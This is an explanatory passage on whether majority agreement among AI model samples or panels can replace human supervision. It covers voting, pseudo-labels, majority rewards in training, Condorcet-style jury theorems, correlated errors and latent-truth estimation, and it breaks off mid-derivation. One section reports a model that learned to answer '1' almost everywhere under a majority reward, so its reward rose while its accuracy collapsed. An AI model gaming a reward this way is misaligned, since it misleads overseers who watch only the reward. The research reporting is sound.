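# When majority agreement among AI model samples can replace human supervision

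## The question and the terms needed to answer it

A language model, the kind of AI system behind chatbots, can give different answers when asked the same question many times. Suppose a developer gives a model the same competition mathematics problem 16 times. Nine responses end in 84, four end in 42, and the other three all differ. Nobody has the answer key, so the developer could pay a mathematician to solve the problem or accept 84. Developers now use the most common answer in place of human judgement to grade work and train models, as well as to answer questions. Whether this is wise depends on why the nine responses agree. They may agree because 84 is correct and sound reasoning tends to lead to it, or because the model tends to make one particular mistake and made it nine times.

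Both things happen. In *When Does Overriding the Majority Vote Help?*, Ma and Zhang (2026) tested votes of this size on 150 recent contest problems, using three models that anyone can download, and had the answer keys to check the results. The most common answer was correct in 78.4% of cases. In roughly another 9%, a correct answer appeared among the 16 responses but lost the vote, and in the remaining 12% or so, none of the 16 was correct.

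### How a model casts different votes

A language model writes a response one token at a time, a token being a word or part of one. At each step the model computes a probability for every possible next token, and the software draws one at random according to those probabilities. A different draw early on can change the rest of the reasoning and the final answer. Each complete response is called a sample. A setting called temperature controls how random the draw is. At temperature 0 the software always takes the most probable token, so in principle the response never changes, but in practice it still can. *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, a technical post from the AI company Thinking Machines, attributes this remaining variation mainly to server load, because the number of requests processed together affects the rounding in the arithmetic. Developers who want to take a majority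 vote set the temperature above 0 so that the samples can differ.

To count the votes, a program extracts the final answer from each response and standardizes the formatting, so that two ways of writing the same number count as one answer. Ma and Zhang standardized the answers without using the answer key, and treated a response with no usable answer as an abstention. Researchers call the most frequent answer the majority answer, even if it gets no more than half the votes. *Decomposing Wrong-Consensus Agreement in LLM Self-Consistency* (2026) uses the same rule, so five votes out of 16 are enough if no other answer gets more than four.

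### What people normally supply

Human supervision can mean writing the correct answer to a question, grading a piece of work, or picking the better of two responses. The most trusted labels are called gold labels. They usually come from agreement among experts or from extensive quality control (Calderon, Reichart and Dror, 2025, *The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge*).

Human supervision costs money and time. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) says that labelling data takes a lot of human labour, and *Statistical Foundations of Reinforcement Learning* (2026) says the same of collecting preferences, even though each one is only a choice between two answers. He, Zuo and colleagues (2026), in *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?*, point out that as models reach or pass expert level in specialised fields, reliable correct answers also become hard to get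 at any price. This is a harder problem than cost, because when no expert can supply the answer, experts can't easily check whether the one most samples agree on is correct.

### Three jobs for agreement

The least ambitious use of majority agreement is to choose an answer. The developer samples the model several times, gives the user the majority answer, and discards the other responses. *Self-Consistency Improves Chain of Thought Reasoning in Language Models* (2022) introduced the procedure for this use, and sampling one model several times and taking the majority answer is still called "self-consistency".

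Developers can also use agreement to label or grade data. They may add the majority answer to a dataset as if an expert had provided it, or have several models vote on whether an essay or a piece of code is good and use the result as the grade. A pseudo-label is an unchecked answer that developers treat as correct for training.

The most ambitious job is supplying the reward in reinforcement learning. The model produces several responses to a question, a scoring rule gives each response a number called the reward, and an algorithm adjusts the model's weights (the internal numbers that determine its behaviour) to make high-scoring responses more likely and low-scoring ones less likely. The updated model then produces new responses, and the cycle repeats. *Deep Learning for Physicists* (2026) explains that the update is the same as in ordinary training on text, except that each response counts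 in proportion to its reward. The algorithm works the same way wherever the reward comes from. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, which *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) describes in detail, the reward comes from a second model trained to predict human preferences. For mathematics, a program can compare the final answer with a known correct one, and the resulting reward is called a gold reward.

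*TTRL* (Zuo, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) trains a model without a known answer. The method draws 64 responses to a question, finds the majority answer, and trains on 32 of the responses. Each of the 32 receives a majority reward, which is 1 if the response matches the majority answer and 0 if it does not. If the 16 responses in the opening example were training data, the nine that ended in 84 would each earn 1 and the other seven would earn 0, whatever the true answer was.

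A wrong majority answer does more harm with each successive use of agreement. If the developer is only choosing an answer, one person gets one wrong answer, the model doesn't change, and the next question gets a new vote. A wrong label lasts longer. In a test set, it lowers the score of every system that answers the question correctly, and in a training set, any model trained on it can learn the mistake. But the label doesn't change, so someone who finds the error later can correct it and redo the test or training.

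When the majority answer determines the training reward, a wrong majority changes the model that produces the next samples. *Tool Verification for Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (Liao, Röhrich and colleagues, 2026) describes a loop in which a popular wrong answer wins the vote, training makes it more probable, and it wins the next vote by more. Samples with the right answer receive no reward and become rarer. *Don't Peek at the Answer* (2026) records an extreme case, in which a small model, Qwen3-1.7B-Base, drifted towards answering "1" to almost every question under a majority reward. Its samples then agreed nearly perfectly, so the average reward rose from 1.354 to 1.996, and a developer who watched only the reward would have thought the training was going well. Accuracy fell from 44.0% to 2.4%, about the share of questions to which the answer was 1.

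Not every error spreads like this. A training step pools many questions, and the mistakes on them may push the model in unrelated directions and largely cancel out. The ranking of the jobs depends on how far a mistake can spread and how hard it is to undo.

### Two kinds of voters

The 16 votes in the example all came from one model. A developer could instead use a panel, a set of different models that each vote on the same question. *Agentic retrieval-augmented reasoning reshapes collective reliability under model variability* (2026) did this with 34 models and a set of radiology questions. It measured consensus as the fraction of models that chose the most popular option, and separately recorded whether that option was correct.

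Repeated samples from one model differ only by chance. The model's training data and misconceptions stay the same, so if it has learned a false rule about some type of problem, it may apply that rule again in each new sample. Sampling is good at exposing slips, such as a dropped minus sign in one response out of ten. A panel of models from different companies might also expose misconceptions, since models that don't share one model's misconception could disagree with its answer.

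How far that hope is justified is an empirical question, and there is reason for caution. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) tested nine models from seven model families and estimated that, because they tended to fail on the same items, their votes carried about as much information as two independent votes. The standard theorems in favour of majority voting assume that voters' errors are independent, which cannot be established by counting the voters.

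### Modal answers and false majorities

Sixteen samples give only a rough estimate of how often a model gives each answer to a question. With unlimited samples, one answer would normally be the most common, and this is called the modal answer. The majority answer is the most common one in the samples actually drawn, so it can differ from the modal answer. In the example, suppose the model were equally likely to answer 84 or 42. Among 13 samples that gave one or the other, 84 would still lead by nine to four or more about 13% of the time.

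A false majority is a case in which the majority answer is wrong. *On the Reliability of Majority-Vote Pseudo-Labels in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) separates two ways this can happen. The modal answer, which is the one the model is most likely to give, may be correct but lose the vote by chance, or it may itself be wrong. Drawing more samples helps in the first case. In the paper's simplified setting with two possible answers, the chance that the majority answer differs from the modal one shrinks exponentially as the number of samples grows. When the modal answer is wrong, more samples only make the majority more likely to agree with it.

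Taking more samples can make a majority vote less accurate. Suppose a question has two possible answers and a model is right 45% of the time. The majority of 15 samples is right with probability of about 0.35, the majority of 101 with probability of about 0.16, and the majority of 1,001 with probability of less than 0.001. *When More Sampling Hurts* (2026) shows that, in general, as samples accumulate, the vote settles on the modal answer, right or wrong, and accuracy over a set of questions settles at the fraction whose modal answer is correct.

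The developer generally cannot spot the bad questions from the votes alone. Wang and colleagues argue that identifying a wrong modal answer usually requires some outside source of supervision, since a model that strongly favours a wrong answer produces the same lopsided tally as one that strongly favours a right answer. Larger majorities are still more likely to be correct on average. In one trained model that *RESTRAIN* (2025) examined, the probability that the most frequent answer was correct fell almost in a straight line as its vote count fell, so nine votes out of 16 should inspire less confidence than 15. But that trend was measured across many questions using the answer key, and it doesn't establish whether this particular 84 is correct. Liao and colleagues also found that the share of false majorities rose sharply on harder benchmarks, where a substitute for human answers would be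 most welcome.

### What it means to stand in for supervision

Majority agreement can replace human supervision when it leads to nearly the same answers, labels or trained model as correct human supervision would have. For choosing an answer or labelling data, we can test this by taking a majority vote on questions with known answers, keeping those answers hidden during the vote, and then comparing. For training, we can train one copy of a model with a majority reward and another with a gold reward on the same questions, then compare the two resulting models. Beating the starting model is much easier than matching the model trained with the gold reward, so it isn't enough to show that agreement can replace supervision. Zuo and colleagues make both comparisons and treat training on the true answers as the practical upper limit for their method.

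A pseudo-label can be a poor label but a serviceable reward, so evidence about one use does not automatically apply to another. *Wrong Votes, Right Gradients* (2026) reports that majority rewards moved five models in almost the same direction as gold rewards did at each point it examined, although full training with gold rewards finished ahead. It argues that the directions can match however often the labels are wrong, provided the errors do not share a direction. By the same reasoning, a fairly small number of wrong labels could do real damage if they all pushed the model the same way.

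The word "correct" in the definition also matters, because people make mistakes. Under a different standard, a model only has to do as well as the people it would replace. Calderon and colleagues devised a test of this in which at least three people label the same 50 to 100 items. The test leaves out each person in turn and compares how well that person and the model match the remaining people, with an allowance for the model being cheaper. The model may replace the people if it wins against at least half of them. *AltRA-Test* (2026) adapts the idea to projects in which different people label different items. It swaps one human label for the model's and checks whether agreement within the mixed group is about as high as in an all-human group. This is a sensible standard for deciding whether to replace annotators, but a model that shares their misconceptions will pass.

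All of this assumes that each question has a correct answer. A contest problem has one even if nobody involved knows it, but some other tasks may not. Kohli's panel judged, among other things, whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither, and the "correct" label was whichever one most of 100 human annotators had chosen. On some items those annotators split almost evenly between the three labels, so calling a panel's answer wrong there means very little. When the question is which of two poems is better, a majority may reflect a widespread taste, but there may be no correct answer.

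Majority voting also needs answers that can be counted. Final numbers are easy to compare, but two good summaries of the same article may not have a sentence in common, and a plain tally would record them as different answers with one vote each. He et al. note that this limits agreement-based rewards, since many tasks lack a suitable way to extract an answer and a rule for deciding when two answers match. One remedy is to group responses by meaning first. EMPO, a method they list, does this and rewards each response according to the share of samples in its group. *LLM Post-Training* (2025) mentions a variant of self-consistency that extends the procedure to summaries and open-ended questions. But the grouping is itself a judgement, usually made by software. If the software groups "the drug is safe in pregnancy" with "the drug is not safe in pregnancy", votes for the right answer also count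 towards the wrong one.

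## Jury theorems with independent and with dependent votes

The usual argument for trusting a majority dates from 1785, when the French mathematician Condorcet asked how often a jury reaches the right verdict if each juror is only somewhat reliable. He concluded that a large enough jury is almost always right. *A latent dimension of Condorcet's jury theorem for multiple AI advisers* (Sasahara, Naito and Fujie, 2026) finds the same logic behind self-consistency and panels of models. The mathematics is undisputed, but it is hard to tell whether a model's samples or a panel's votes meet the theorem's conditions.

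### Condorcet's theorem

Suppose a question has two possible answers, one of them correct. Each of n voters picks the correct answer with the same probability p, which is greater than one half. The votes are also independent, so learning that one voter was right tells us nothing about whether another was. If n is odd there can be no tie, and the probability that the majority is correct is

P(n) = Σ C(n, k) · pᵏ · (1 − p)ⁿ⁻ᵏ, summed over k from (n + 1)/2 to n.

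Here k is the number of correct votes, and C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose which k voters are right. If three voters each have accuracy 0.6, all three are right with probability 0.216 and exactly two with probability 0.432, so the majority is right with probability 0.648. Condorcet's theorem states that P(n) rises as n grows through the odd numbers and approaches 1.

Adding voters two at a time shows why. Two new voters can change the result only if the existing majority leads by one vote and both of them vote with the minority. They are p/(1 − p) times as likely to correct a wrong majority as to overturn a right one. At p = 0.6 that ratio is 1.5, so each added pair makes the majority more accurate. When p is below one half, the ratio is less than 1 and each added pair makes the majority less accurate.

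How fast the probability rises depends heavily on p. List and Goodin (2001) calculate in *Epistemic Democracy* that when each voter has accuracy 0.6, the majority is correct with probability 0.753 for 11 voters, 0.926 for 51 and 0.979 for 101. When each voter has accuracy 0.51, the probability is only 0.737 even with 1,001 voters.

### More than two answers

A contest problem has far more than two possible answers, and a model may well be right less than half the time. List and Goodin proved a jury theorem that can apply even then. It assumes that each voter chooses independently among any number of options and is more likely to choose the correct one than any single wrong one. The correct option is then more likely than any other to get the most votes, and the probability that it does approaches 1 as voters are added.

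In one of their examples, each voter chooses among five options, picking the correct one with probability 0.35, one wrong option with probability 0.2 and the other three with probability 0.15 each. The correct option wins outright about 51% of the time with 11 voters and 97% with 101. In another example, voters choose among three options, picking the correct one with probability 0.40 and the wrong ones with probabilities 0.35 and 0.25. These voters are individually more accurate, but the correct option wins only 41% of the time with 11 voters and 69% with 101. Individual accuracy matters less than the correct option's lead over the strongest wrong one, which is 0.15 in the first example and 0.05 in the second.

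A model can gain a lot from voting even if it makes many mistakes, as long as they are scattered across different wrong answers. On a yes-or-no question, every mistake gives the same wrong answer, so the model must be right more than half the time. When the answer can be any number, a much lower accuracy may be enough, unless a common mistake leads to one particular number. If a model is right 35% of the time and makes that mistake 40% of the time, the vote becomes more likely to pick the wrong number as samples are added.

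### Why samples of one model are both independent and correlated

Whether Condorcet's theorem applies to repeated samples from one model depends on whether we are looking at one question or many, so two opposing views are each partly right. One is that the theorem does not apply, because samples that share the same weights and training data cannot be independent. The other is that it does apply, because each sample is a separate random draw.

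When the question, model, prompt and settings are all fixed, every sample is a new draw from the same set of probabilities, and a wrong first sample does not make the second any likelier to be wrong. Sasahara and colleagues point out that the binomial formula is exact in this case, provided nothing about the prompt or the way the model runs changes between samples. Critics usually doubt the independence condition, but here it holds by construction. The competence condition can still fail, because the model's probability of answering this question correctly may be below one half, or lower than its probability of giving some particular wrong answer. The vote converges on the model's most likely answer, whether or not that answer is correct.

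Suppose the model answers half of a set of yes-or-no questions with accuracy 0.9 and the other half with accuracy 0.3. A single sample is right 60% of the time. A developer who knew only that figure might put 0.6 into Condorcet's formula, which would give the predictions in the last column of the table.

| Samples per question | Right on the 0.9 questions | Right on the 0.3 questions | Right overall | Condorcet's formula with p = 0.6 |
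|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 90% | 30% | 60% | 60% |
| 3 | 97.2% | 21.6% | 59.4% | 64.8% |
| 11 | 99.97% | 7.8% | 53.9% | 75.3% |
| Unlimited | 100% | 0% | 50% | 100% |

Voting makes this model worse. The 0.9 questions have only ten percentage points left to gain, while the 0.3 questions have thirty to lose.

The formula misleads the developer because the samples are correlated across the whole set of questions. If the developer draws a question at random and the model's first sample is right, the question is probably one of the easier ones, and a second sample is right with probability 0.75. If the first sample is wrong, that probability falls to 0.375. Neither sample influences the other, but both depend on which question was drawn. Knowing the true answer would not remove this correlation, so the samples lack conditional independence, which requires that one vote give no further information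 about another once the true answer is known.

This is why two recent papers can seem to contradict each other. Sasahara and colleagues treat samples of a fixed model as independent, while *State-dependent error correlations shape voting thresholds in committees of AI agents* (Li and Hai, 2026) reports a median correlation of 1.00 between repeated samples of the same model. The two are compatible because the samples are independent within a question, and Li and Hai measured correlation across hundreds of items.

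Philosophers had found the same problem with human juries. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* (2021) describes a tension between the theorem's two main conditions, that votes are independent and that each voter is more likely to be right than wrong. To make votes independent, we have to hold fixed everything that affects several voters at once, such as misleading evidence or a confusing question. But when those fixed circumstances are misleading, voters are no longer more likely to be right than wrong. If we average over all circumstances instead, voters look competent again, but their votes are correlated. Except in unusual cases, we can justify either condition but not both.

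Dietrich and Spiekermann avoid this problem with a theorem, described in the encyclopedia, that has a weaker competence condition and a more modest conclusion. Voters may be worse than chance on some questions, but an accuracy of 0.7 must be at least as common as one of 0.3, 0.9 at least as common as 0.1, and so on for every pair that adds up to 1. Larger groups are then at least as reliable as smaller ones. As groups grow, their reliability approaches the share of questions on which voters are more likely right than wrong, plus half the share on which they are exactly at chance. If a model has accuracy 0.7 on 60% of questions and 0.3 on the rest, one sample is right 54% of the time, a majority of 11 samples 58%, and the majority approaches 60% as samples are added. The model in the table does not meet the condition, because its accuracy is 0.3 on half the questions and 0.7 on none.

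### Wrong modal answers and sampling variation

For questions with two possible answers, Wang and colleagues combine their two causes of a false majority in an exact formula. For a given question, let B be 1 if the modal answer is wrong and 0 if it is right. Let V be the probability that the majority of m samples differs from the modal answer. The probability of a false majority is then

U = B + (1 − 2B)V.

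So U equals V if the modal answer is right and 1 − V if it is wrong.

Taking more samples changes only V. Wang and colleagues show that V is at most exp(−2mg²), where g is the distance between the model's accuracy on the question and one half. Because g is squared, halving it quadruples the number of samples needed for the same bound. Bringing the bound down to 5% takes 10 samples at accuracy 0.9, 150 at accuracy 0.6 and about 15,000 at accuracy 0.51. The bound can be well above the true value. At accuracy 0.3 with 11 samples, the bound is 41% and V is 8%. With more than two answers, a similar bound holds for each rival to the modal answer, with g equal to half the modal answer's lead over that rival.

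In the example with accuracies 0.9 and 0.3, where half the modal answers are wrong, the bound guarantees that 101 samples bring the error rate within 0.03 percentage points of 50%. Drawing a thousand samples instead only makes the majority answers, including the wrong ones, slightly more consistent. Wang and colleagues compared 16, 32 and 64 samples per question while training a small mathematics model, and found that larger numbers made the majority answers steadier from one training step to the next.

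### Voters who follow a leader or share evidence

How well a panel of different models avoids one model's wrong modal answers depends on what the models have in common. Their votes can be statistically dependent even if the models run separately and none sees another's vote. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls it a tempting mistake to infer statistical independence from the fact that voters do not affect one another. People who vote in secret may still have heard the same false testimony, and models may have learned from the same erroneous web page.

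Boland, Proschan and Tong gave an early mathematical treatment of dependence between votes in 1989. *Bridging Dependence* (Karge, 2026) restates their model, in which each voter copies a non-voting opinion leader with probability π and otherwise votes independently. The leader and the voters all have accuracy p. Each voter is right with probability p + π(1 − p) when the leader is right, and with probability p(1 − π) when the leader is wrong. Karge shows that the correlation between any two votes is π².

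Suppose each voter alone is right with probability p = 0.8 and copies the leader 30% of the time. When the leader is wrong, each voter is still right with probability 0.56, so a large enough group outvotes the error. If voters copy half the time, that probability drops to 0.4, and a large group is wrong whenever the leader is. The majority of an unlimited group is then right 80% of the time, no more often than one voter alone. Large groups stop correcting the leader's errors at a copying probability of 0.375, which corresponds to a correlation of only 0.14 between votes. A developer who saw a correlation that low might reasonably think the panel was close to independent.

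Ladha's 1992 model does without a leader. It works with the correlations between pairs of voters and, as Karge notes, limits their average. A short calculation shows why the average matters. If every pair of votes has correlation r, the share of correct votes among n voters has variance

p(1 − p) · [r + (1 − r)/n].

Adding voters shrinks only the second term in the brackets. With p = 0.8 and r = 0.25, the share of correct votes averages 80%, but its standard deviation never falls below 20 percentage points, however many people vote. If r is small enough, the share rarely drops below half and the majority stays reliable.

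Dietrich and List (2004), in *A model of jury decisions where all jurors have the same evidence*, observed that in earlier models of this kind, a large group could still become infallible as long as the correlation was not too high. They thought this implausible for real juries, because all jurors see the same evidence, however many of them there are. For example, if the wind has blown an innocent person's hair to a crime scene, a thousand more jurors would all see the same misleading hair.

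In Dietrich and List's model, the truth affects the votes only through the evidence. A juror is competent if they are more likely than not to read the evidence as an ideal observer would. Dietrich and List prove that as a jury of competent jurors grows, its majority converges on this ideal reading, and the probability of a correct verdict converges on the probability that the evidence is not misleading. Suppose each juror reads the evidence correctly with probability 0.7 and the evidence is misleading in 10% of cases. One juror is right 66% of the time, and the majority verdict of 11 jurors is right 84% of the time. Accuracy approaches 90% as the jury grows, because adding jurors corrects misreadings of the evidence but cannot make up for misleading evidence.

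The model fits a panel of AI systems that all receive the same retrieved document. If the document is out of date, the systems may read it perfectly and agree on an answer that is no longer true. Giving each system its own search would help more than adding systems, unless the searches all lead back to one source.

### The error floor of the one-factor model

Dietrich and List treat evidence as either misleading or not, but in practice a shared influence usually comes in degrees. Li and Hai apply a standard model of such graded influence to committees of AI agents. The model comes from the study of credit risk, where a recession can push many borrowers into default at once.

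Each voter i gets a score on each question,

Zᵢ = √ρ · W + √(1 − ρ) · εᵢ.

The common factor W has the same value for all voters on a question, and we can think of it as how misleading the question is. The term εᵢ is the voter's own random error. W and εᵢ are independent, and both follow the standard normal distribution, the bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The parameter ρ lies between 0 and 1 and is the correlation between two voters' scores. A voter is right if the score is at most Φ⁻¹(p), where Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of Φ, and Φ(x) is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below x. This cut-off gives every voter an overall accuracy of p.

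To find what unlimited voters can achieve, fix the value of W at w. The only randomness left is in the voters' own errors, so the votes are now independent, and each is right with probability

q(w) = Φ((Φ⁻¹(p) − √ρ · w)/√(1 − ρ)).

By Condorcet's theorem, an unlimited majority is right if q(w) is above one half and wrong if it is below. Since Φ(0) is one half, q(w) drops below one half exactly when w exceeds Φ⁻¹(p)/√ρ. The probability that a standard normal variable is that large is

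Φ(−Φ⁻¹(p)/√ρ),

and this is the error rate that remains after any number of votes.

For voters with accuracy 0.8, Φ⁻¹(p) is about 0.84. With ρ = 0.5, dividing by √0.5 gives 1.19, so the floor is Φ(−1.19), or about 11.7%. A single voter is wrong 20% of the time, a majority vote of three about 16%, and a majority vote of 11 about 13%, so almost all the possible improvement comes from the first dozen voters. If the voters were independent, a majority vote of 11 would be wrong only about 1.2% of the time. The floor approaches zero as ρ approaches 0, and a single voter's error rate as ρ approaches 1. Li and Hai measured correlations mostly between 0.24 and 0.85 for pairs of models from different families. At accuracy 0.8, correlations in that range would put the floor between about 4% and 18%.

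The floor equals the share of questions on which the voters are more likely wrong than right, as in the example with accuracies 0.9 and 0.3, but here accuracy varies over a continuous range. Unlike in that example, voting always helps if overall accuracy is above one half, because the bell curve guarantees that an accuracy of 0.7 is more common than one of 0.3, and likewise for any two accuracies equally far above and below one half. A developer who fits this model to a panel therefore assumes from the start that voting does no harm.

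The value of ρ is the correlation between the hidden scores, not between the votes. With p = 0.8 and ρ = 0.5, the ordinary correlation between two votes is about 0.29. If an opinion leader produced that same correlation between votes, the majority's error would approach 20% as the panel grew, compared with 11.7% under the hidden-score model. Two panels with the same individual accuracy and the same correlation between every pair of members can therefore differ considerably in how much voting reduces their error. The majority's error depends on how often most members are wrong at once, which correlations between pairs do not fully determine.

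A stricter rule, such as requiring a two-thirds majority, doesn't remove this minimum error rate either. Li and Hai prove that when errors are correlated both on items that deserve approval and on items that don't, every rule based only on the votes leaves some error, however large the committee. A different threshold can still be worthwhile because it trades one kind of mistake for the other, and wrongly approving a faulty program may be worse than wrongly rejecting a sound one.

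### What a split vote shows

It is natural to read disagreement as a warning. Yet independent voters disagree often, even when their majority is almost certainly right. Sasahara and colleagues define a visible split as at least two votes on each side. With K independent voters of accuracy p, and q written for 1 − p, its probability is

1 − qᴷ⁻¹(Kp + q) − pᴷ⁻¹(Kq + p).

For 20 voters with accuracy 0.9, the probability of a split is 61%, while the probability of a correct majority is above 99.999%. Splits become more common as voters are added, because a larger group is more likely to include two who are wrong. At accuracies below 0.8, splits eventually become more common than correct majorities, starting at 14 voters for accuracy 0.7 and at six for accuracy 0.6.

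A lack of disagreement can therefore be more worrying than disagreement. Twenty independent voters with accuracy 0.9 on every question should be unanimous only about 12% of the time. If a real panel with the same average accuracy is unanimous much more often, some questions may be easier than the average suggests, or the members may differ in accuracy. Sasahara and colleagues argue that any extra agreement these two factors don't explain is evidence that the votes are dependent.

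The winning margin also affects how likely the majority is to be right. If voters are independent, their accuracy p is known and the two answers were equally likely beforehand, the odds that the majority is right are (p/(1 − p)) raised to the power of the margin. At accuracy 0.7, a vote of 8 to 6 gives odds of (7/3)², or a probability of 84.5%. Before anyone counted the votes, the probability that the majority of 14 would be right was 93.8%, so a narrow result justifies some loss of confidence. The formula depends only on the margin, so votes of 501 to 499 and 2 to 0 would also give 84.5%.

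That last result looks absurd, and it would be for samples of a language model, because the developer doesn't know the model's accuracy on the particular question. A thousand independent voters who were each right 70% of the time would almost never split 501 to 499, so anyone who saw that split should conclude that their accuracy on this question was close to one half, not the 70% assumed in the formula.

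A large vote does narrow the possibilities. Goodin notes that if 60% of a large electorate backs one of two propositions, average accuracy must be either 0.60 or 0.40, and we still have to decide which. For a model, that takes some knowledge of how often it strongly favours a wrong answer. Suppose the model with accuracies 0.9 and 0.3 answers a question 100 times. The majority is right if the split is near 90 to 10, because the question is then one the model handles well, and wrong if the split is near 70 to 30. A developer who knew this could accept the minority answer on every 70–30 question and be right nearly every time, but would have to learn it from questions with known answers. Even that knowledge would not help if the model had accuracy 0.1 on the weaker questions, since both kinds of question would then produce the same tallies.

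### When unanimity is weak evidence

If we know that voters are independent and better than chance, a unanimous vote is the strongest evidence they can give. The probability that it is correct is 1/(1 + (q/p)ᴷ), where K is the number of voters, p is each voter's accuracy and q is 1 − p. For ten voters with accuracy 0.8, this is more than 99.9999%. According to Sasahara and colleagues, the "paradox of unanimity" described by Gunn and colleagues in 2016 shows that overwhelming agreement becomes less reassuring once we allow for a systematic failure that could make the voters fail together.

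Suppose a panel of models checks whether proofs are valid, and half the submitted proofs are valid. In 95% of cases, each model judges correctly with probability 0.8, independently of the others. In the other 5%, a shared failure makes every model approve the proof, whether or not it is valid. For example, a software fault might cut off the second half of the proof, where any mistake would be.

If the proof is valid, all ten models approve it with probability 0.95 × 0.8¹⁰ + 0.05, or about 0.152. If the proof is invalid, they all approve it with probability 0.95 × 0.2¹⁰ + 0.05, or almost exactly 0.05. By Bayes' rule, the probability that a proof approved by all ten is valid is 0.152/(0.152 + 0.05), or about 75%.

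Approval from a single model would have given a 77% probability that the proof is valid. Three approvals out of three would have given 90%, the highest that unanimous approval can reach in this example. Each additional approval then lowers the probability, because even when a proof is valid, ten judgements unaffected by the shared fault would usually include at least one mistake, so the fault becomes the more likely explanation for unanimous approval. With 20 approvals out of 20, the probability is 55%, barely higher than before the vote.

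Now suppose nine models approve and one objects. The objection rules out the shared fault, since under the fault every model approves. The votes are then independent, and the margin of eight gives odds of 4⁸, or 65,536 to 1, that the proof is valid. The objection therefore raises the probability that the proof is valid from 75% to more than 99.99%.

The numbers are this extreme because the imagined fault always produces complete agreement. If a model occasionally objected even under the fault, one objection would be much weaker evidence that the fault was absent. The effect also depends on the kind of failure. In Dietrich and List's model, jurors misread misleading evidence as often as they misread good evidence, so unanimity is no sign that the evidence is misleading. Each extra vote for guilt then still raises the probability of guilt, but only up to a ceiling. If guilt and innocence are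 initially equally likely and the evidence misleads in 10% of cases either way, the ceiling is 90%. A court that required 95% could never convict on the jury's vote, however many jurors agreed.

Li and Hai find the paradox in the one-factor model as well. It arises when errors are more strongly correlated on bad items than on good ones, for instance because reviewers tend to miss the same bug in a flawed program. In a very large committee, the best rule may then be to approve an item only if the share of votes in favour falls within a middle range, and to reject it if approval is nearly unanimous. This rule requires an estimate of how often committee members fail together, which the votes on a single item cannot provide.

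## Statistical models that infer truth from agreement alone

A panel's votes on hundreds of questions contain more information than its votes on a single question, which cannot show how often the panel fails together. If one model keeps disagreeing with eight others that mostly agree with each other, it is probably the weakest of the nine, and we can infer this without an answer key. A latent-truth model makes this inference precise by estimating the unknown correct answers together with each voter's reliability. It can recover every voter's accuracy from the votes alone if their errors are independent, but if some voters share errors, it can rank the worst voters first.

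### Dawid and Skene's error tables

The best-known model comes from medicine, where several observers may record different things about the same patient. *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Observer Error‐Rates Using the EM Algorithm* (Dawid and Skene, 1979) showed how to estimate each observer's error rates when nobody knows the patient's true response.

The model gives every voter an error table, whose entry e(k, c) is the probability that the voter answers k when the truth is c. Suppose an AI judge approves 95% of good essays and 40% of bad ones. Its rejection is much stronger evidence than its approval, because it rejects bad essays 12 times as often as good ones but approves good essays only 2.4 times as often as bad ones. A plain majority vote gives approvals and rejections the same weight.

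The model assumes that votes are conditionally independent. It also assumes that a voter's table is the same for every question, so no question is harder than another.

If we knew the true answers, we could fill in the tables by counting. If we knew the tables, we could work out the probable answers with Bayes' rule. We know neither, so the procedure alternates between the two, as the documentation for Toloka's *DawidSkene*, a software version of the model, sets out. Given the current tables, the probability that c is the true answer to question i is

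Tᵢ(c) ∝ π(c) · Π e(k, c),

where π(c) is the share of questions whose true answer is c, and the product runs over all voters, with k standing for each voter's actual answer. Given these probabilities, the new table for a voter is

e(k, c) = (sum of Tᵢ(c) over the questions where the voter answered k) / (sum of Tᵢ(c) over all questions).

The new π(c) is the average of Tᵢ(c) over all questions. A natural starting value for Tᵢ(c) is the share of votes that c received on question i. The two steps then repeat until the values converge.

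Suppose three voters with accuracies 0.9, 0.8 and 0.7 answer a question whose correct answer is equally likely to be yes or no before anyone votes. The most accurate voter says yes and the other two say no. Yes has a weight of 0.9 × 0.2 × 0.3 = 0.054 and no has 0.1 × 0.8 × 0.7 = 0.056, so the probability of no is 51%. When the procedure recalculates the tables, this question counts as 0.51 of a no question and 0.49 of a yes question.

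*Unsupervised Ensemble Learning with Dependent Classifiers* (Jaffe, Fetaya and colleagues, 2015) notes that the quality of the procedure's solution depends critically on where it starts. The procedure also needs enough questions to estimate each judge's table, which has 25 cells if the judge scores essays from 1 to 5. In *AGORA* (Ahn, 2026), the scores that Dawid and Skene's model inferred from five AI judges on 1,600 news summaries had a rank correlation of 0.555 with human ratings, against 0.521 for a simple average. On random sets of 50 summaries, almost all of this advantage disappeared, with correlations of 0.529 and 0.526. Ahn's own method replaces the table with one reliability number and a few thresholds per judge, and reached 0.550 on the small sets.

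Once we have the accuracies, the best way to use them is a weighted vote. Ai, Pan and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Majority Voting*, prove that if votes are conditionally independent and the order of the K answer options is random, a voter with accuracy p should get the weight

ln[(K − 1)p/(1 − p)].

On a yes-or-no question, a voter with accuracy 0.9 should count for as much as 5.4 voters with accuracy 0.6. If all voters are equally accurate, they get equal weights and the best rule is a plain majority vote. Repeated samples from one model are equally accurate, so estimating reliability can improve on majority voting only for a panel whose members differ in accuracy.

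### Recovering three accuracies without an answer key

In a simple case, three voters are enough to learn who is right from votes alone. Let the true answer y and the votes v₁, v₂ and v₃ be coded +1 for yes and −1 for no, and suppose that both true answers are equally common. The product v₁y is +1 when voter 1 is right and −1 when voter 1 is wrong, so its average is a₁ = 2p₁ − 1, where p₁ is the probability that voter 1 is right. This average is 1 for a voter who is always right and 0 for one who flips a coin.

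We can't observe v₁y, but we can observe v₁v₂, which is +1 when the two voters agree and −1 when they disagree. Since y² = 1, this equals (v₁y)(v₂y). If the errors are independent, the average of the product is the product of the averages, so

m₁₂ = a₁a₂, m₁₃ = a₁a₃ and m₂₃ = a₂a₃,

where m₁₂ is the average of v₁v₂, and so on. Multiplying the first two equations and dividing by the last leaves a₁², which gives

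a₁ = √(m₁₂m₁₃/m₂₃).

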